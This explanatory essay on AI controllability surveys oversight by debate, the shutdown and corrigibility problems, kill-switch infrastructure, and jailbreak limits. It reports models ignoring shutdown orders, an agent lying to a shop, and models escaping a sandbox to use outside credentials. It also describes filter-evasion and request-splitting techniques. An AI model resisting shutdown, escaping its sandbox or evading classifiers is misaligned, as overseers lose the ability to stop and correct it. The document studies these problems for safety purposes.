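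An overseer may not have to be as capable as the system it checks, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with a pencil. Debate is meant to extend this advantage to questions without such a simple check, by giving each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a theoretical result in its favour. If both debaters play optimally, a judge with modest computing time can correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory but that might take an astronomical amount of time.

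Actual judges gain much less from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose human judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). Combining several people's votes, weighted unequally, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

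Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. These results are a problem for any plan to automate the whole chain of oversight.

So debate helps people and a single adviser does not, which matters because most chatbot users have only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many human errors in earlier experiments of this kind arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Even with debate, Carro's judges were wrong on more than 40% of two-choice questions. Model-written critiques also help people find flaws in summaries and code, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but the critics sometimes invent problems.

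The multiplication example makes checking look easier than it often is. One run can confirm a suspected backdoor, but ruling out backdoors or forbidden outputs is much harder. Most safety questions require a checker to rule something out, so checking has less of an advantage over producing where that advantage matters most. The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one in the heading: with the methods researchers have tried, oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. How quickly that happens depends on the task, and developers have some choice over which tasks they give a system.

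### Premise 4: When harm is irreversible, any failure rate is too high

Even if the three earlier premises were true without qualification, they would show only that control is imperfect. To conclude that imperfect control is "not enough", Yampolskiy adds that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

The best argument that general AI cannot be controlled is that even a small risk of losing control accumulates over repeated attempts. According to a formula from Engels and colleagues, if each attempt to oversee a superintelligent system has an independent chance p of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, that chance falls to half after 69 attempts, and if p is 0.1 per cent, it does so after 693. However small p is, if it stays the same and the attempts continue forever, people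 will almost certainly lose control eventually.

But p can change. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and halves with every attempt because people learn from each one. The chances then add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 per cent, so control lasts for ever with a probability of at least 98 per cent. This would take remarkable progress, and the projections of Engels and colleagues suggest the opposite trend for systems that keep getting stronger. Still, the example shows that control can be imperfect at every attempt without being certain to fail eventually.

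The theorems also don't supply a value for p. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But blocking something harmless also counts as an error, and a controller that blocks whatever it can't verify makes only that kind of error, as long as its definition of harm is right and its hardware works. Both can fail, but the remaining risk then comes from ordinary engineering, as it does with bridges, and not from the halting problem.

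People also accept small chances of irreversible harm in other fields. According to Engels and colleagues, the United States requires the rate of core damage in nuclear reactors to stay below one in 10,000 per year. They also retell a probably apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000. A rule that forbade any risk of catastrophe would have stopped the test, and some readers may think that would have been right. The rule would also forbid smartphones because, as Alfonseca and colleagues observe, nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war.

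A defender can answer that a reactor accident leaves survivors who can build safer reactors, while human extinction does not, and that engineers know far more about reactors than anyone knows about superintelligence. That is a strong reason to demand a very low p and good evidence for it. People must still judge how low is low enough, which depends on what they gain from the system and on the risks of going without it. The premise also does not apply to harms that people can put right, such as a wrongly paid refund that the shop can claim back.

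Some who accept the impossibility results don't accept this premise. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She argues that this is unattainable for a superintelligence and recommends ordinary risk management with a small error rate. Yampolskiy seems to waver. In von Wendt and Ellen's summary, AI becomes safer "in proportion to our efforts", and this is "a lot better than doing nothing". If so, partial safety is possible and worth the effort.

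### How far the proofs reach

Yampolskiy's most direct attempt to prove that general AI cannot be controlled is a paradox. Suppose a system that follows orders literally is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. No system can therefore obey every possible order. But a human employee couldn't obey this order either, and that doesn't mean employers have no control over their staff. The impossibility of obeying a contradictory order doesn't make it any harder to get an agent to stop deleting files.

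The paradox concerns only explicit control, at one end of Yampolskiy's scale. The summary describes the two middle grades, implicit and aligned control, in one sentence as trade-offs between control and safety that guarantee neither. A commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence is a severe problem but objected that nothing in the argument shows that every design in this middle range must fail. The objection seems right. Most systems anyone would want to build lie in that range, and "guarantees neither" is much weaker than the summary's conclusion that "no such design is possible" for a controllable superintelligence.

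Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is more careful. It lists more than 40 results and sorts them by mechanism. Some, like Rice's theorem, concern the limits of deduction. Others concern the limits of learning from limited data, different systems that cannot be told apart, conflicting goals, and computations that would take too long. The survey marks its entry for the uncontrollability of AI as lacking a rigorous proof and adds the note "under degenerate conditions". It concludes that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100 per cent security. The Max Planck Society, where some of Alfonseca's colleagues worked, made a much stronger claim when it announced their theorem as *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

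The theorems establish that no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless, and that a regulator with too few responses cannot hold every outcome fixed. They don't settle whether people can control a particular system, with given permissions, well enough for a given use. They also apply to machines as much as to people. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker there are truths it cannot verify, and infers that AI systems have limits similar to those of humans. A superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem either, so it couldn't infallibly predict what its overseers' programs will do.

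Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists "uninterruptibility", the claim that people cannot reliably interrupt an AI system, as unproven except under limited assumptions. This bears directly on premise 4, because many of a system's failures need not become irreversible if people can interrupt it in time.

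## Whether a system can be stopped and corrected

An order to stop an AI system can fail because the system ignores or interferes with it, or because the shutdown mechanism is slow, broken or connected to the wrong copy. A developer can still cut off a hosted model that ignores instructions, and a model that follows instructions will still stop if the emergency switch doesn't work. The dangerous case is a system that both resists shutdown and can make the mechanism fail.

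### Why a system might avoid shutdown

MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and other games, does not represent the possibility that people could shut it down, and it could not stop them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero with agents that understand the wider world and can act in it. Such an agent's goals may also affect whether it shuts down.

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it does not fear death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving many different goals.

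In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds a gap in this argument. A system may have several goals at once, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying switched on can then help it fetch the coffee and still be the worse choice overall.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close the gap with a theorem. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of values that fits the situations seen in training. In a new situation, each set of values that favours shutdown then has equally likely counterparts, with two of the rewards swapped, that favour carrying on. If there are nine ways of carrying on, shutdown is best only about one time in ten. Thorstad objects that models do carry lessons over to new situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)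 raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which also relies on counting reshuffled values.

Thorstad seems right about today's language models. But if models keep what they learned in training, they may also keep a habit of finishing the task, since training constantly rewards them for doing so.

### The off-switch game

A system might also let people switch it off because it expects them to know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

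Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

A human who never errs would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting would be worth 9.5. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

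0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if e, the human's error rate, is below about 9.5 per cent. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better, by its own estimate, by bypassing the off switch.

The limit on human error gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 99 per cent, it waits only for a human who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it is certain of a good outcome, it gains nothing by waiting, even for a human who never errs.

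Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the robot's calculation relies on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot thinks the chance of harm is 1 per cent when it is really 30 per cent, and its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts at once, for a true expected value of 1, when waiting would have been worth 6.35. It therefore ignores the off switch when it is confidently mistaken, which is when people most need the switch to work. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, raise the same problem for the wider family of systems that learn what people want by watching them.

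The result does not depend on the simple error rate. The original game also covers people who err less when more is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error. A much bigger assumption is that the robot's only goal is the human's good, which no developer knows how to guarantee.

### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues set a broader standard in 2015. Carey and Everitt quote their definition, under which a corrigible system meets at least four conditions:

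1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to build such a system. One early proposal, utility indifference, gives the system as much reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on, so it has no reason to block the order. But it has no reason to maintain a switch that it would use only while shutting down, to make sure that the programmers are well informed, or to avoid creating other systems that resist shutdown. A later version, causal indifference, gives it reasons to prepare for shutdown and to avoid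 creating resistant systems, but still none to keep the programmers well informed. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no known algorithm gave a system reason to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples.

The second condition is also hard to test because it concerns what a system attempts. A tester can see that a statement is false, but not whether the system meant to deceive.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

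Thornley works on a narrower problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes this difficult, since a useless agent could easily meet the other two.

For example, suppose the agent expects a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and can cut that to 10 per cent by interfering. It values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 0. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 and interfering is worth 9, so the agent would give up as much as 4 to interfere. If it valued shutdown more than carrying on, it would try to get someone to press the button. Unless the two values are exactly equal, it has a reason to do one or the other.

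Thornley proves three theorems that cover a much wider class of agents:

- An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
- Agents that discriminate well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- Patient agents will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will pay.

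Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes may prefer to comply. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Thornley excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the shutdown button in itself.

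He argues in his defence that developers would struggle to train a reliable aversion to tampering. What counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by pleasing them. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained models really do "drop it".

The remedy proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's "life" up to shutdown. A POST agent that manages money would reliably choose a larger balance over a smaller one if shutdown came at five o'clock in both cases. But it would choose at random between shutdown at five and shutdown at six, however large the balance at six. Because improving the longer trajectory can't change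 this, the two options don't need to be exactly equal in value.

Thornley proves that an agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) will, under some further conditions, behave as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down. Such an agent would not give up anything to interfere with the shutdown button, since doing so would leave it worse off for any given lifespan. To train such an agent, researchers put it in the same situation repeatedly and reduce its reward each time it picks a lifespan it has picked before. Because it can't remember its earlier picks, its best policy is to choose at random.

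*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports a test on two small language models. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, the models answered 500 new ones in which they could pay to delay shutdown. The average probability of paying fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This is an improvement, but even 23 per cent is still high, and answering questions about shutdown is easier than accepting it in the middle of a job.

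Thorstad objects that POST makes agents pass up gains. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can get three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a POST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. A POST agent could also create other agents that resist shutdown, though exact copies of it would be as neutral as the original.

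### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt include the human in the definition. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it, which could talk a user out of leaving or open a new window after the user closes the old one. They focus on shutdown because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

They write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 for the shutdown of the system and everything it has created, and U for the benefit to the human, with 0 as neutral. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

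- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, for whatever reason, the system always shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, carrying on has a lower expected benefit than stopping. The system must not undermine this.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. The human can expect to be no worse off than neutral if the system shuts down.

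A system also needs to be cautious, because obedience and close monitoring don't guarantee that its owners can stop it in practice. Suppose an office agent has rearranged a company's records so that only it can find anything. It may be obedient, and its owners may be watching it closely, but they will never switch it off because the company couldn't operate without those records.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected outcome is at least neutral. The human asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the system does. The expected outcome is therefore at least as good as stopping, which is at least neutral.

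The main objection is that vigilance requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt accept may be impractical. They also accept that the method depends on measuring concepts such as vigilance and caution, which involve human values. A person could be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, but would then get no use from the system. The guarantee also holds only for a particular system and a particular human, and a developer with a billion users can't show that all of them are vigilant. It also doesn't rule out all manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and still pass.

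### What models do when someone tells them to stop

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published the best-known shutdown experiments in May 2025. Models worked through simple maths problems and learned partway through that asking for another would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's Codex-mini avoided shutdown in 12 of 100 runs even when explicitly instructed to allow it, according to The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure*. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 runs and its o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, o3 avoided shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

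Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later tested thirteen models. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. A user instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when it was told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

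Researchers disagree about what this shows. DeepMind's interpretability team found that two clarifications each eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. One was that the models could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for problems. The other was that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which should make a system with a drive to survive more likely to resist. Thorstad adds that the study covered a single harmless task and that the persistent results came mostly from Grok 4.

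The evidence favours unclear instructions over a survival drive as the explanation for systems resisting shutdown. This is less reassuring than it sounds for whoever has to stop the system, because people don't always write clear instructions in an emergency.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested seven 2026 models on short orders of that kind. It used 50 recorded tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software faults), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding assistant). Each of six orders was inserted at ten points in each recording, one order per test, for 63,000 tests across the seven models. The orders ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up. The model could request a check of the order's digital signature to confirm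 that it came from the authorised operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, or about 1,200 times altogether. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In some of these they hid a false stop order in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where the correct response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results differ greatly between models:

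| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden order, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
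| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A system that stops for anyone is also poorly controlled, because a stranger who can add a line to a file can halt it. Without a signature check, Gemini mostly obeyed both real and false stop orders, while Qwen ignored every false order and nearly half the real ones. Adding a check cut the share of real orders that Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored from 23 per cent to zero.

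Models did not always obey an order with a valid signature. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the order was genuine. Many models cited unfinished work as their reason. Kimi treated the budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 77 per cent of failures without the signature check, the model carried on with the task and neither refused nor asked for a delay.

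On the two benchmarks, the models responded to recordings, and the software did not run the commands they proposed. The tests therefore show whether a model tries to continue, but not how hard it would resist being stopped. The failures look like persistence and suspicion rather than self-preservation, but a system that keeps working after a genuine order to stop is out of control whatever the cause. Qwen, which has the highest failure rate on Terminal-Bench, also has open weights, so its developer can't shut down copies that ignore an order.

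### A stop that does not need the model's consent

OpenAI announced a mechanism of this kind, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it tracks the jobs that use models in the company's research, such as training runs and tests, and can cut off their access to model output.

When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identifier from Control Room. A job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough. Each time the job needs output, it sends its identifier to an inference engine, the system that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or an automated monitor sends Control Room the identifier. The engines then reject the job's requests for any model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI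 ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own job code and change it often, so a safeguard in that code could easily break. All research requests reach the engines through a few common routes, so the check can stop a job everywhere it runs. It works whether or not the model accepts the order to stop, because an agent that gets no output from its model can't choose another action.

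If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, so an attacker who disables it also stops the models. At launch this rule covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI says output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop order. In that time, the agent in the earlier example, which takes 50 actions a second, could take 1,750 more. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that the engines use so they don't have to check for permission every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

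The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, and deciding to give one can take far longer. In a training run in September 2026, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether to intervene, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, Diario TI reports. A faster switch would have made almost no difference. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That is a better default than waiting for proof of danger, but the same agent could take 90,000 actions in that time.

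CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's code may keep running after Control Room cuts the job off. A script that an agent has already started could therefore finish. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, which have separate systems for taking models down. OpenAI searches its own infrastructure for models running outside Control Room, but a copy on someone else's computer could run without Control Room's permission. The company has not published independent tests of the 35-second limit or said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job.

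## Restricting what a released system can do

An off switch helps only after someone notices a problem. Other safeguards work earlier, by limiting what a system will do or is able to do. A developer can add these limits to a general system, or build a system that is less general or less of an agent. ChatGPT, Claude and their main competitors are built the first way, so there is much more evidence about that approach.

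### Limits around a general system

The simplest limit is trained refusal. During fine-tuning, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. This training changes the model's weights and needs no extra software, but it does not guarantee a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested a sample of attack prompts written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to help its developer find weak points. The prompts succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one trained to refuse. The difference is small, but the sample leaves out casual users who give up after one refusal.

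A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads each request, or the answer as the main model writes it, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. In the same test, a classifier for requests cut the attackers' success rate to 2 per cent, and a second one for answers cut it to 0.5 per cent. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. The protection ends once the main model's weights are public, because anyone can then run a copy without the classifier.

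A developer can have a weaker model answer requests that a classifier blocks. When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model, on cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers remove most of its advantage in this dangerous field without reducing its other abilities.

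Tool permissions limit an agent regardless of what it tries to do or what its user asks for. For example, no prompt can make an agent send an email through a tool that only saves drafts. Permissions help less when an agent misuses one it needs for its job. The refund agent lied to the shop through the same messaging tool it needed to request the refund. An outsider can also exploit an agent's permissions by planting instructions in something the agent reads.

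Permissions also have to hold when an agent tries to get around them. Anthropic tested this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and in most of them the agent could only solve the task by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, which is a big improvement but still more than 50 scenarios. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

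Identity checks establish who is making a request, which neither the model nor a classifier can determine from the text alone. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The hard category is "high-risk dual use", which includes breaking into a system to test its defences. A criminal and a hired tester do much the same things, but only the tester has the owner's permission. An identity check can distinguish them unless the criminal has stolen the tester's account or the tester is dishonest.

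A developer that cannot check users' identities may have to suspend access for everyone to restrict a few. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

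### Rare is not impossible

Some researchers have tried to prove that limits of this kind must fail. Their results are narrower than the general impossibility theorems, but more useful to a designer because each shows where a particular safeguard is weak.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study behaviour that training has made rare. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

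P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved component and α is its weight, which training is meant to make small. A prompt changes the balance between P₋ and the other component, P₊. By Bayes' rule, adding a sentence that is ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊ multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by ten.

Suppose α is one in a million. Six such sentences bring the odds of bad behaviour to even, and eight bring its probability to about 99 per cent. More training might cut α to one in a billion, but an attacker would then need only three more sentences to reach the same odds. The prompt length needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so a model is safe against every prompt only if α is exactly zero.

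The proof assumes that the two components differ enough for a prompt to keep favouring one of them, that prompts can be as long as necessary, and that no other system checks them. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it may be hard. Developers can work on each of these points. Limiting prompt length would help, but customers pay for long prompts, and TecAdmin (2026) lists a limit of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data to try to make α zero for that knowledge, although a capable model might work out some of it from the rest. They can also add a classifier, which the theorem doesn't cover.

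### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out a weakness in classifiers. A user can split a forbidden request into questions that are each permissible, then combine the answers. A filter that judges one exchange at a time will correctly allow every question under its own rule. To keep the user from getting the full answer, it would have to block some questions that honest people also need to ask.

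In many parts of biology, legitimate work is hard to separate from dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

The argument depends on the user being able to divide up the task and reassemble the results. Someone who can do that already understands much of the task, so splitting probably helps experts more than novices. The argument also depends on nobody looking at the parts together. A developer can follow an account across many conversations, which makes splitting harder, but it can't see what the same person asks a competitor's model or one running on their own computer. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where the usual question is who may have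 access to what. That approach favours checking users' identities over improving filters.

### A filter weaker than the model

Filters have to use little computation because they run on every request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic messages that take a minimum amount of computation to read, which is within the model's limits but beyond the filter's. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

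These theorems rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. They also show that such models exist, not that every model on the market is one. A filter could refuse anything it can't read, much as a cautious controller refuses programs it can't prove safe, but this would block some honest users' requests. The developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, which might double the cost.

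Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter outside the model is not enough and that the judgement has to come from within the model. This does not rule out a filter that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If the model has decoded what a prompt means, its activations should contain some trace of that meaning.

### How well current classifiers hold

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a linear probe, which scores how harmful the exchange looks by multiplying the model's activations by fixed weights and adding the results. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the paper estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion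 for a small separate classifier. In training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not get a whole answer flagged.

The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to a second stage, a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. In the final score, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Using both works better than using two ordinary classifiers, because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier.

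Red-teamers attacked this system and three earlier designs to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
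|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that gets all eight answers.

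The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the discoveries are independent, testing a design no better than the first would still reveal one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

Paid volunteers may not be the strongest attackers either. They found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, although the time this took had risen from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart.

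Evading a classifier can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known evasion methods to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

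A successful bypass matters less if attackers could already do the same things without it. The government order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It has since proposed a severity scale that gives a jailbreak the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing new. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but each powerful model on the market then makes the next one's failures look less serious. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an earlier disagreement, in which a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards soon after launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

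Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### The cost to honest users

Even an accurate classifier will mostly refuse harmless users, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a service gets a billion requests a week, and one in a million comes from someone planning serious harm. A classifier that refuses 0.05 per cent of requests, the rate for the newest design in the table, would refuse 500,000 a week. Even if those included all 1,000 dangerous requests, 499 of every 500 refusals would go to harmless users.

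Developers can choose how many harmless requests to block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably benign, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. It calls this a "safety margin". For Fable 5, the company made the margin larger than in any earlier release and blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" got the user a weaker model. Anthropic argues that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone else.

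The number of blocks has since fallen sharply. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure for Fable 5.1 in September, probably for the same improvement, and also reports roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Help Net Security reports about 55 per cent fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 in November than for Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology.

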